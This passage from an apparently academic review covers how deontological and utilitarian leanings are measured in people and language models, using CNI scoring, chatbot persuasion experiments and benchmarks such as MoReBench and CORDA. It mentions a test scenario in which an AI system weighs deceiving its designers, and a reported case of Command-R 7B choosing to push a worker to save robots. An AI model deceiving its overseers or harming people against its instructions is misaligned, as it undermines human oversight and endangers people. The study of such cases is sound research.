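| Give the fatal drug | Cramps | Not acting | Not acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.168 |
| Send her home | Cramps | Acting | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.748 |
| Send her home | Death | Not acting | Acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.448 |

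C, N and I can also be calculated from the probabilities of acting. The two drug versions differ by 0.468 − 0.168 = 0.3, which is C. The two versions in which results count against acting differ by 0.448 − 0.168 = 0.28, which is (1 − C)N, so N is 0.28 / 0.7 = 0.4. The remaining 0.168 is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), so I is 0.6.

The model has only three unknowns to account for four observed probabilities, so it may not fit the data. In this example, the probabilities for the two quarantine versions must also differby 0.3, and real answers will rarely match that exactly. Researchers therefore find the values of C, N and I that best fit the data and check how large the remaining discrepancy is. Gawronski and Ng report that the fit has been adequate in all but a few studies.

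### Evidence for the two methods

Gawronski and Ng found 33 papers that used the CNI model, with 67 studies and 16,532 participants. In one study, American online workers took the test twice, a month apart. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. Cronbach's alpha was around 0.7 or a little higher for C and N, but for I it was 0.53 the first time and 0.37 the second. Conclusions about a general reluctance to act (I) therefore rest on a rather poor measurement. In *Assessing the Deontology-Utilitarian Index*, Odgaard (2018) noted that the original article on process dissociation had not reported alpha, and he made calculating it one of the aims of a partial replication.

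The results on psychopathy make the best case for the CNI model. Across the available studies, psychopathic traits correlated −0.45 with N and −0.15 with C. People high in psychopathy are more willing to sacrifice someone because they respond less to norms, and if anything they care slightly less about the greater good, whereas traditional dilemmas had suggested that they care more about it.

Separating the parameters can also reveal differences that would otherwise cancel out. People are less sensitive to norms when asked whether they would perform an act than when asked whether it is acceptable (r = −0.15), but they prefer inaction more strongly (r = 0.22). These two shifts push answers to a traditional dilemma in opposite directions, and do the same to D in process dissociation, which combines the two tendencies. So a person's answer to "Is it acceptable?" may not be comparable to a chatbot's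 answer to "Would you do it?"

Results from dilemmas do not always agree with those from statement scales. Religious people scored higher on deontology in the German study, but religiosity has no reliable relationship with N in the pooled CNI studies (r = −0.10). Religious people may endorse absolute rules more readily without applying norms more strictly to cases, or they may not differ from others on the norms in the CNI dilemmas, which concern harm and care. Either way, it would be unwise to treat the two kinds of score as interchangeable.

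Researchers disagree about whether the CNI model can score individuals. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, say that it cannot and use a different statistical model to get individual scores from the same dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng say that it can if each person answers enough dilemmas. The original battery had 24 dilemmas, which gives six answers per person for each version, so changing one answer moves an observed probability by 17 percentage points. A later battery has 48 dilemmas.

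Studies of the same influence can also conflict. Chen and colleagues found that people who felt more stressed were less sensitive to norms and more sensitive to consequences, the opposite of their prediction. In an earlier Chinese experiment, acute stress made students more sensitive to norms. The two studies examined different kinds of stress and used different analyses, so neither refutes the other, but the effect of stress remains uncertain.

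An outside assessment was less favourable to dilemmas in general. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or validated measures of life-and-death moral decisions, 17 of which used dilemmas. They judged each study on nine properties, including internal consistency, construct validity and agreement between repeated measurements. They considered only two measures sound, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and the Defining Issues Test. The first asks people how much they agree with statements, and the second asks which considerations matter in a dilemma, so neither infers a moral outlook from choices alone. Ni and colleagues thought even these two were too narrow to serve as a gold standard, and they criticised researchers for rarely checking how the different measures relate to one another.

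### Baron and Goodwin's objections

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) criticized the CNI model, arguing that participants tended to disagree with its designers about which option had the better results and which one a moral norm supported. If so, C and N may not measure what their names suggest. The nurse who opposed the transplant because people would stop going to hospital might also refuse to give the student the fatal drug for the same reason. She would be thinking only about results, but her answer would count against C.

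Gawronski and Ng answer that the model describes behaviour, not thoughts. N measures how far choices conform to a norm, whether or not the person has the norm in mind. This position is consistent and answers the objection to the model. But if choices show only conformity with a norm, they do not show that the person holds a deontological principle, which is much of what the dilemmas were supposed to show.

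A later item-by-item analysis found one faulty scenario. Answers to the abduction dilemma, which drew on ISIS's beheading of the American journalist James Foley, did not properly reflect the change from a proscriptive to a prescriptive norm. Answers to the other scenarios followed the changes in results and norms as intended. Gawronski and Ng report the recommendation to drop the abduction dilemma, which leaves 11 scenarios in four versions each, or 44 dilemmas.

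Baron and Goodwin also pointed out that the model depends on what they call "perverse responses", in which someone goes against both the norm and the better result. The respondent in the table gives the student a fatal drug to spare other people stomach cramps about 17 per cent of the time. Some such answers may come from people who misread the question. Gawronski and Ng object to the word "perverse", since some people really are indifferent to harm and others avoid acting. But they concede that if everyone's choices followed results perfectly, or norms perfectly, the usual procedure could not estimate the other two parameters. A language model that gives the same answer every time could easily produce such a pattern.

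Another objection is that the tree puts C before N, although a tree with N first fits any set of answers equally well. Putting N first changes the probabilities in the table from 0.4 to 0.28 for N and from 0.3 to 0.42 for C, so a respondent who seemed more sensitive to norms than to results now seems more sensitive to results. When researchers reanalysed the data from the original CNI article with N first, all the original findings held, which is reassuring for comparisons between groups of people. But an N larger than C does not justify calling any one person or chatbot "more deontological than utilitarian".

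The CAN algorithm, a simpler scoring method, avoids the problem because it doesn't use a tree. Its C score is the rate of acting when the benefits are greater minus the rate when they are smaller. Its N score is the rate of acting under prescriptive norms minus the rate under proscriptive ones, and its A score is the overall rate of acting. These scores can be computed even for perfectly consistent respondents, but they often correlate, so researchers studying one have to control for the other two.

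None of these scoring methods fits an ordinary deontologist very well. Someone who thinks the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue would never give the fatal drug. She would send the student home if the worst that could happen to others were stomach cramps, but not if children might die. The CAN algorithm gives her 0.5 for C and 0.5 for N, as though she were half a utilitarian. The CNI model fits her badly because it requires consequences to have the same influence under both kinds of norm, and for her they matter only in deciding whether to rescue. To get the highest N, she would have to save the student at the risk of many deaths, which few deontologists would demand.

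Gawronski and Ng accept that a preference for inaction could itself be deontological, since it conforms to the maxim "first, do no harm". They therefore avoid the word "deontology" when discussing CNI results. Researchers who call N a deontology score are making a stronger claim than Gawronski and Ng do.

### Dilemmas given to language models

Dilemmas are much more common than statement scales in research on language models. One attraction is that researchers can reuse the scenarios, and even the answers, from earlier studies of people. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had already answered. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others, contrary to the common belief that AI systems simply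 maximise results.

Beyond that, the comparison is hard to interpret because the scenarios differ in many ways. Six asked respondents to rate a direct harmful act, an indirect one and doing nothing from 1 to 7, while others asked for a yes or no. One was a COVID-19 scenario in four CNI-style versions, but the patient on the ventilator was the respondent's own son, which brings in a parent's special obligations. Three others asked about keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé and having lunch with a judge to win a case. These set honesty or fairness against self-interest, and a utilitarian has no obvious reason to favour the selfish option. A model that alternates between "deontological" and "utilitarian" answers across these scenarios may just be responding sensibly to different questions. Even rewording the trolley problem can change ChatGPT's answer.

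*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) made better use of the separation between C, N and I. The study tested six language models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable the acts were. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and gave final ratings in private.

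After discussion, the models rated harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable in personal dilemmas, which involve direct harm such as pushing someone. Discussion raised the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 80 per cent. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as the one with the switch. All six models shifted on personal dilemmas, Gemma 3 the most, but GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three.

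Human groups, like the models, become more willing to sacrifice one person after discussion, but the CNI dilemmas and other tests suggested that the models do not deliberate as people do. An earlier study had found that the human shift came only from greater sensitivity to consequences. In the language models, the shift went with weaker sensitivity to norms in some cases and with greater impartiality between strangers and familiar people in others. Keshmirian and colleagues say that they are describing patterns in the models' output, not processes inside them. The comparison is still a good example of what the method can do, because a count of utilitarian answers would have shown only that people and models had moved in the same direction.

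### An experiment on changing people's scores

Lyu and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot would change people's process dissociation scores. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. They measured these scores with 10 congruent and 10 incongruent dilemmas.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all of them with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a judgment after each conversation. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again. The table shows their average scores, standardised so that zero is roughly the overall average and one unit is about one standard deviation.

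| Chatbot | Score | Before | After chatting | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontology | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarianism | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontology | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarianism | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other largely unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontology and 0.98 in utilitarianism, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, and about 72 per cent of the gain in deontology and 81 per cent of the gain in utilitarianism remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian effect lasts better, because only the decline in deontology was statistically significant. But the two declines were of similar size (0.23 and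 0.16), so the evidence for this is slight.

The first experiment had no control group that took the test three times without talking to a chatbot. The second, with 274 Americans, had a control group that answered without a chatbot, but no test beforehand and no follow-up. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarianism scores by 0.67 standard deviations and had no significant effect on deontology scores.

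Participants in the second experiment also said whether they would vote for 11 new policies. The increase in deontology scores produced by the deontological chatbot was associated with less willingness to vote for each of them. Deontology might explain opposition to torturing terrorists, but it less clearly explains opposition to abortion rights, assisted dying, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination all at once. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more wary of active choices that might do wrong and so preferred to leave things as they were. That sounds at least as much like a preference for inaction as like respect for moral norms, and a higher D score could reflect either. The four-version CNI dilemmas would have been a better test of what the chatbot had taught participants.

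The experiments suggest that a person's deontology score is not a fixed trait, but they do not show that the score is unreliable. The one-month correlations of about 0.8 for C and N measure how well people keep their relative positions when nobody is trying to persuade them. If a chatbot raised everyone's score by the same amount, those correlations would stay just as high. Deontological tendencies could be fairly stable from month to month and still respond to persuasion, just as body weight is fairly stable but responds to a change of diet.

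It is less clear whether the chatbots changed a general tendency. People's scores came from the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so at the follow-up they might have remembered an argument about a particular case, or just the answer they had settled on. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as evidence that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested this directly.

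The experiments used GPT-4o for both the deontological and the utilitarian chatbot, and a validation study confirmed that each gave answers in line with its assigned principles. Anyone scoring GPT-4o on the same dilemmas would therefore need to report the instructions it was following, because the score would reflect both the model and its instructions.

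## The case for scoring reasons and the application of theories

The nurse and the neighbour give the same verdict on Transplant, but only the nurse's reason is about results. A test that doesn't measure this difference leaves out a large part of deontological reasoning. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price, as duty requires, but does so because it is good for business and not out of duty.

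Someone's reasons also help to predict their answer to the next case. If the nurse learned that nobody would ever find out about the operation, she might change her mind, but the neighbour would not, because secrecy would not help the man on the operating table. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an AI model could reach acceptable decisions through flawed reasoning and then go wrong in new situations.

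Language models will give reasons for their choices on request, but those reasons may have little to do with the choices. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) tested this by replacing three models' own reasoning on 30 dilemmas with arguments written by philosophers. The models changed their choices in between 1 and 10 per cent of cases when the argument supported their original choice, and in between 81 and 92 per cent when it supported the other option. Written reasoning can therefore determine a model's choice. But a model that follows an argument it is given might still be influenced by things that never appear in its own arguments.

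Researchers have scored reasons in two main ways. They can classify the reasons that respondents volunteer, which may reveal a leaning towards one theory. They can also tell respondents which theory to apply and mark the result, which tests their skill at applying it.

### An early test of duties and excuses

The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, didn't score models' reasons or their application of theories, but its deontology section was an early attempt to test whether models could tell good moral reasons from bad ones. Some items pair a request with a proposed excuse. In an item of this style, someone might ask "Could you water my plants this weekend?" The reply "But I'll be abroad until Monday" would be a reasonable excuse, while "But I watered mine yesterday" would not. Other items pair a role with a proposed duty. For example, a lifeguard should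 watch the swimmers but has no duty to buy them lunch. The model labels each excuse or duty as reasonable or unreasonable.

The items come in groups of four that share a request or role, and a model gets credit only if it labels the whole group correctly. Random guessing would therefore get only one group in sixteen right. The rule also makes scores look low, since a model that labels 90 per cent of single items correctly, with independent errors, would get only 66 per cent of the groups right.

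These items cover only duties that arise from requests and roles, and the conditions that cancel them, which is a small part of what Ross had in mind. None tests whether someone may break a promise to do more good elsewhere, or use one person to save five. A utilitarian could get almost every item right, because fulfilling these duties, such as a lifeguard's duty to watch swimmers, also makes people happier. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) places ETHICS among the benchmarks that mainly check whether a model's outputs match predefined labels. A high score on the deontology section shows a good grasp of ordinary expectations that nearly everyone shares, including people who are not deontologists.

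### Classifying the reasons that models give

Samway and colleagues let the models supply the reasons. Their method, MoralLens, uses 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the model must decide which to save. The groups contain between one and five people and differ in age, gender, social status or fitness, so a model might choose between a boy and an elderly man, or between five criminals and one doctor.

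After reading about 100 responses from various models, Samway and colleagues drew up a list of 16 kinds of reason, eight for each theory.

| Counted as consequentialist | Counted as deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save those with the longest left to live | Choose at random |
| Save those who may contribute most in future | Follow the law |
| Save those who have contributed most in the past | Protect the vulnerable |
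| Save those with the most dependents | Protect the underprivileged |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Put the innocent before serious wrongdoers |
| Save those whose survival would inspire others | Give weight to the well-being of animals |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone may survive | Put humans before animals |

Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each piece of reasoning and assigned one or more of these labels. On a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand, it achieved an F1 score of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false ones. Samway and colleagues then calculated what they call the CDGAP:

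CDGAP = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

It runs from −1, when every reason is deontological, to +1, when every reason is consequentialist.

In half of the comparison, the models reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other half they decided first and then explained their decisions. The table gives the average CDGAP for each type of dilemma.

| Reasons given | Age | Gender | Social status | Fitness | All |
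|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| After the decision | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Samway and colleagues summarise this by saying that reasoning before the decision tends to favour deontology, while later explanations shift towards consequentialism. The shift is clear and appears in all four types of dilemma. The claim about reasoning before the decision is harder to defend, because the overall average of 0.05 is slightly consequentialist, with about 53 consequentialist reasons for every 47 deontological ones. Without the age dilemmas, which invite talk of years left to live, the average would be −0.05, so whether the models lean towards deontology before deciding depends on which dilemmas the researchers include.

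Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size, which is unsurprising because "save the most lives" then gives no reason to prefer either side. Six models trained to deliberate at length before answering generally used more consequentialist reasons than similar models without this training, and four of the six had a CDGAP above zero.

Models that reasoned first also saved the larger group more often. They averaged 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the larger group, compared with 0.64 for models that decided first. So their reasons became more deontological while their choices came closer to what a utilitarian would recommend. The label for treating everyone as equal helps to explain this. Models whose reasons received this label more often were also more likely to save the larger group, and utilitarians also count everyone's welfare equally. A model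 that reasons "each life counts the same, so five count for more than one" may get a deontological label for the first half of the thought.

In one clear published example of this, a model had to choose between two criminals and two women. It reasoned from what it called a utilitarian perspective, found no ground for preferring either pair, and picked the first. The classifier labelled the reasons as equality and random choice, both of which count as deontological. The other column also has problems, because saving people for their past contributions looks like an act of gratitude, which Ross considered a duty in its own right, and it need not produce any future benefit.

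Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory. The dilemma is also a limitation because it gives models little occasion to mention promises, lies, consent or using someone as a means, and the list of reasons includes none of these. The brakes have failed and somebody will die, so a model can discuss whom to save without addressing whether killing is worse than letting die. Even a perfect classifier could find only the kinds of deontological reasoning that these scenarios bring out.

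### Applying a theory on request

A researcher can ask a model to reason as a Kantian and have experts specify what a good Kantian answer would contain, rather than look for signs of Kantian reasoning in whatever it writes. Chiu and colleagues took this approach in MoReBench-Theory, which accompanies their larger benchmark. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Scanlon's contractualism, Gauthier's contractarianism, Bentham's act utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics. Gauthier holds that moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain, whereas Scanlon gives particular weight to the strongest complaint that any individual could make against a principle.

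The scenarios come from the same sources as those in the larger benchmark. In one scenario from the larger set, an AI system that has found a way to create highly capable counselling chatbots must decide whether to mislead its designers about the chatbots' capabilities. The deception would make the designers more comfortable releasing the chatbots, which could then help more people in crisis. A Kantian answer should presumably address the fact that the designers cannot consent to a plan that depends on deceiving them. A utilitarian answer should compare the help to patients with the damage to trust.

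Experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric for each scenario, listing things that a good answer should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The score is the percentage of the total weight, ignoring signs, that an answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. If a rubric had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 points out of 8 and score 75.

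OpenAI's language model GPT-oss-120b judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human experts on 100 scenarios from the larger benchmark. Its lowest F1 score in any category was 0.76, while agreement between two experts fell as low as 0.73. The model therefore marks answers about as well as a second expert would, at least for the general scenarios. Chiu and colleagues did not report a separate check for the theory scenarios, where marking may require distinguishing a Kantian argument from one that merely mentions respect.

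The table gives scores for the final responses of three models from 2025 and the average for all 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested. "High" refers to how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

| Model | Kant | Scanlon | Gauthier | Bentham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-high | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 66.4 |
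| Average | 77.4 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 76.0 |

GPT-5-high scored about equally well on every theory in the table, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.6 points lower on Gauthier's theory than on Kant's. This may be because Kant appears much more often in the writing that models learn from. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the popularity of Kantian and utilitarian ideas in academic literature may explain why models do well on both.

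These scores do not show that any of the models is a Kantian. The prompt named the theory, defined it in about a paragraph and told the model to base its reasoning and decision on it. GPT-5-high scored 81.3 when told to reason like Kant and 80.7 when told to reason like Bentham, and nobody could be committed to both theories at once. A utilitarian professor who teaches Kant would also do well on the Kantian scenarios. A gap between these scores is better understood as a difference in skill than as the "partiality" towards certain theories that Chiu and colleagues describe.

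Even if the scores measure skill, there is reason to be cautious about the differences between theories. Each theory has its own 30 scenarios and rubrics, so Gauthier's may just have had more demanding criteria. Chiu and colleagues ran a statistical test on the models' thinking traces, the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, and found significant differences between theories (F(4, 52) = 19.71). Those degrees of freedom match a test on 14 models with one average per theory. Such a test shows that the pattern holds across models, but not that it would hold for new scenarios.

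Scores also depend on whether the marker reads the model's final answer or its thinking trace. On the Kantian scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.9 for its final answers but only 44.6 for its thinking traces, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2 and 68.2. The traces of commercial models are usually summaries provided by the company, so a low score may mean only that the summary left out a good argument.

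### What the rubrics reward

A model can lose points on a rubric because it reasoned badly, or because it made a good argument that the rubric's author did not anticipate. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that such unanticipated arguments account for much of the models' apparent weakness. Their evidence comes from the general MoReBench scenarios, not the theory set, but both sets are scored by the same method.

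They first asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done, instead of analysing it. They then checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric covered. On 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.0 when it wrote a rubric and 70.9 when it wrote an ordinary answer. The difference was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, which scored 86.2 and 53.5. The models could evidently list many considerations that their ordinary answers left out, so the scores depend partly on the output format.

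Writing a list is easier, however, because the writer does not have to weigh anything or reach a decision. Llama's list even scored higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.6), a far more capable model. Zhu and Lazar distinguish between knowing what matters, which a list can show, and organising it into a reasonable answer. A test of deontological reasoning should give the organising at least as much importance. Almost anyone can list "the designers would be deceived" as a consideration, but a Kantian also has to explain why it settles the question.

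Length has a similar effect, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report scores multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. Across the five theories, GPT-5-high scores 79.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 64.8 before this correction, but after it GPT-5-high scores 18.8 and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 22.9. Neither ranking is obviously right, because uncorrected scores favour long answers, while the correction would halve the score of an answer that was twice as long but made the same points.

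Zhu and Lazar also checked the criteria against the instructions given to the philosophers, which said that a criterion should describe something most good answers would contain, not something specific to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent of the criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which another model reviewed. After the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16 points.

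That result shows how much the score depends on wording, but it does not establish that 89.3 is the right score. More general criteria are usually easier to meet, whether or not the original ones were unfair. The rewriting also reduced the differences between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Small models may be that good at basic moral analysis, or the new criteria may no longer measure what the better answers add. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models that took the revised test, so a separate check by philosophers would have been valuable.

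Other evidence supports the complaint that the original rubrics missed good reasoning. To check their benchmark, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write arguments of about 500 words on 30 scenarios and to make them as good as a trained philosopher's. These arguments averaged 53 and 55 out of 100 under the same marking system, while the models' final answers averaged 72.3 on the public scenarios. Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, we can't tell whether a score of 60 is above or below the human level. This small comparison suggests that 60 may be above it, although the scenarios were not identical and the models' answers tended to be longer. The experts probably scored lower because even a good short essay develops a few points and leaves out many others that a rubric rewards, rather than because the models were better philosophers.

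The omissions may particularly affect deontological reasons. Zhu and Lazar compared human and model rubrics for 100 scenarios and counted the considerations that appeared in only one of them. Pooled over 11 models, 50 criteria about respect for dignity appeared only in the models' rubrics and 4 only in the human ones. For deception or manipulation, the counts were 185 and 23. Criteria about a general duty or right more often appeared only in the human rubrics (101 against 31). These counts are rough, since a language model assigned the categories, but they suggest that a single expert's list can easily leave out a consideration that Kant would have thought decisive.

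In the theory set, the rule about generality needs some adjustment because a Kantian rubric should reward Kantian arguments, though there is more than one kind. The definition in the prompt treats the formulas of universal law and humanity as equivalent. Kant held this view, but Korsgaard's argument about lying to a murderer calls it into question. A rubric that requires respondents to imagine everyone adopting the same policy will penalise a good argument from the formula of humanity.

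### Giving models an order of priorities

CORDA, a benchmark by Singh and colleagues, measures whether a model can follow a stated order of moral priorities. It scores actions and does not use rubrics. Its 90 dilemmas involve risks to people, animals and robots in scenarios such as runaway trolleys, medical treatment, crowded lifeboats and burning buildings.

The researchers give the model a ranked list of rules. The Utility ordering tells the model to minimise harm first to humans, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process ordering puts a ban on directly harming humans before the rule to minimise harm to them, then applies the same pair of rules to animals and robots. Two further orderings add a rule about harm to the agent itself. Ten small and medium-sized models answered each dilemma with and without the list. Unlike MoReBench-Theory, this design can separate a model's own tendency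 from its ability to apply priorities that someone else has chosen. The answers without the list come closer to showing the first, and the answers with the list show the second.

Each rule gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average:

M = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The last rule has a weight of 1. Each higher rule's weight is the sum of all the weights below it, plus 1, divided by a constant β. These weights are meant to make a failure on a higher rule outweigh any success on the rules below it.

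With the instructions, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the Dual-Process ordering and between 0.72 and 0.93 on the Utility ordering. Singh and colleagues conclude that models are better at yes-or-no rules, such as "do not directly harm a human", than at proportional ones, such as "minimise the share of humans harmed". They attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid anything resembling harm but gives them less practice comparing harms.

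The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between orderings is weak evidence for it. Singh and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that scores on different orderings are not comparable. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and a proportional rule's score is the share of people who escape harm. In the footbridge case, the Dual-Process ordering has two relevant rules, with weights of 20 and 1. Refusing to push the man satisfies the first rule completely and saves one person out of six, so the score is (20 × 1 + 1 × 1/6) / 21 = 0.96. The Utility ordering has only one relevant rule, and pushing the man saves five people out of six, so the score is 5/6 = 0.83. A model that followed both orderings perfectly would still seem better at the first. If the real scoring works similarly, some of the gap comes from the formula.

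Scoring each rule in the Dual-Process ordering separately avoids that problem. Nearly all models scored well on the rule against directly harming humans, and they differed more on the rule to minimise the number of humans harmed. But the rule against direct harm sometimes requires a model to let more people die, so a model that follows the ordering correctly will lose points on the lower-ranked rule.

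The most informative results come from cases with the same instruction and the same numbers. In the switch case, all ten models turned the trolley in over 90 per cent of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten refused to push the man in more than half of the runs, even under the Utility ordering, where the instruction was to save as many people as possible. They followed the instruction even less often when it meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a patient's organs. The difficulty doesn't seem to lie in proportional reasoning itself, since the models evidently could compare five deaths with one in the switch case. The cases differed in how directly the models would have to cause the death.

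Singh and colleagues call a case "uncorrectable" when the model's choice is wrong according to the ordering both with and without the instructions. Depending on the model, 14 to 27 per cent of cases were uncorrectable. Some of these are real failures. In one dilemma about a fire, Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, although the Utility ordering put human life first. Its stated reason was that the robots could help rescue humans in future. Other cases are less clear. A human deontologist told to follow the Utility ordering might also refuse to take a patient's organs, and few people would call her uncorrectable.

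### Whether a test should have a correct verdict

The objections to these tests all arise because moral questions often lack an agreed answer. Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench on the idea that a good test of moral reasoning, unlike a mathematics test, should allow for several defensible conclusions. They argue that a marker should check whether someone noticed the relevant considerations and weighed them sensibly. Deontologists' disagreement about lying to a murderer supports this, since anyone writing a benchmark with one correct answer would have to take a side.

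The idea also seems to work in practice. In the check with 30 scenarios, one group of experts argued for one option and a second group for the other. Their average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 did not differ significantly, so the rubrics did not systematically favour either side. The system did distinguish between arguments that the experts deliberately wrote to be good, middling or poor.

Rubrics can still favour particular moral views. In one general scenario, a climbing team must decide whether to continue towards a summit when a member shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric deducts three points if an answer claims that one option is "universally the correct option". Humility may be wise in this case, but the criterion would penalise absolutists for their moral view. The instructions to the philosophers also allowed a rubric to require a particular verdict, especially when an AI system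 must act by itself or when all reasonable arguments support the same verdict.

That last exception is hard to avoid, because a thoughtful defence of pushing the maintenance worker to save the robots shouldn't get full marks. Some verdicts are also mistakes once a test specifies a theory. Kant's theory forbids making a false promise to get money, so an answer that permits it misapplies the theory, however many considerations it mentions. Graders can mark that answer wrong without deciding whether Kant was right. They should be more lenient where his followers disagree, such as over whether it is permissible to lie to the murderer at the door.

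Ignoring the verdict would also make the test easy to pass with fluent writing. Command-R 7B's explanation correctly stated that minimising harm to humans came first, and a marker checking whether it identified the top priority might well have given it credit. A marker could see the mistake only by comparing the explanation with the act. Zhu and Lazar accept that the current rubrics cannot properly check whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. To do that, a marker would have to score the reasons and the verdict together, and treat a conclusion that contradicts its premises as an error under any theory.

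## Is rejecting utilitarianism the same as being a deontologist?

Researchers often measure how utilitarian people are and call the low scorers deontologists. This makes sense if utilitarianism and deontology are opposite ends of one dimension. If they are separate dimensions, a low scorer could be a Kantian, an egoist or someone who can't bear the thought of hurting anybody, and researchers would need to measure deontology separately to identify the deontologists.

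The tests described so far differ on this. Piazza and Landy place everyone on a single scale, while Robinson scored his deontological items separately. Process dissociation and the CNI model also give separate scores for utilitarian and deontological tendencies.

### Evidence for a single dimension

*Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* (Laakasuo and Sundvall, 2016) analysed 12 sacrificial dilemmas common in moral psychology. In nearly all of them, including the footbridge case, the respondent can save several people by killing or injuring one with their own hands. People rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable this was, and high ratings counted as utilitarian.

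In the first of three studies, 156 people responded to 12 dilemmas in a laboratory in Helsinki. A parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those random data would produce, supported a single factor. All 12 dilemmas loaded on it, with loadings between 0.46 and 0.79. Three dilemmas about sacrificing children also tended to group together, but in one version of the analysis the group included the footbridge case, which doesn't involve children. Laakasuo and Sundvall therefore saw no good reason to treat the group as a separate factor.

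The second study used confirmatory factor analysis on answers from 346 people recruited through Finnish student unions. The model had one factor but allowed the three child dilemmas to share variance that the factor didn't explain. It fitted well, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.06. Laakasuo and Sundvall then made the same allowance for two dilemmas set at sea, which raised the CFI to 0.97. Adjusting a model to one sample can fit it to chance patterns, so they tested the adjusted version on 517 new people from Finland and the Netherlands. The CFI was 0.96, and the loadings were about the same. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three studies.

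Laakasuo and Sundvall suggest that a single cognitive mechanism may produce the answers, but finding a single factor is weak evidence for this. Suppose each rating depends on how much a person cares about saving the larger number (b) minus how strongly they object to the killing (h). If b and h carry the same weight in every dilemma, the ratings vary along one dimension, b − h, even when the two attitudes are unrelated. Someone with b = 6 and h = 5 gets the same score as someone with b = 2 and h = 1. Saving more people always requires harming someone in these dilemmas, so the first attitude always raises the rating while the second lowers it, and the analysis cannot separate them.

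### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

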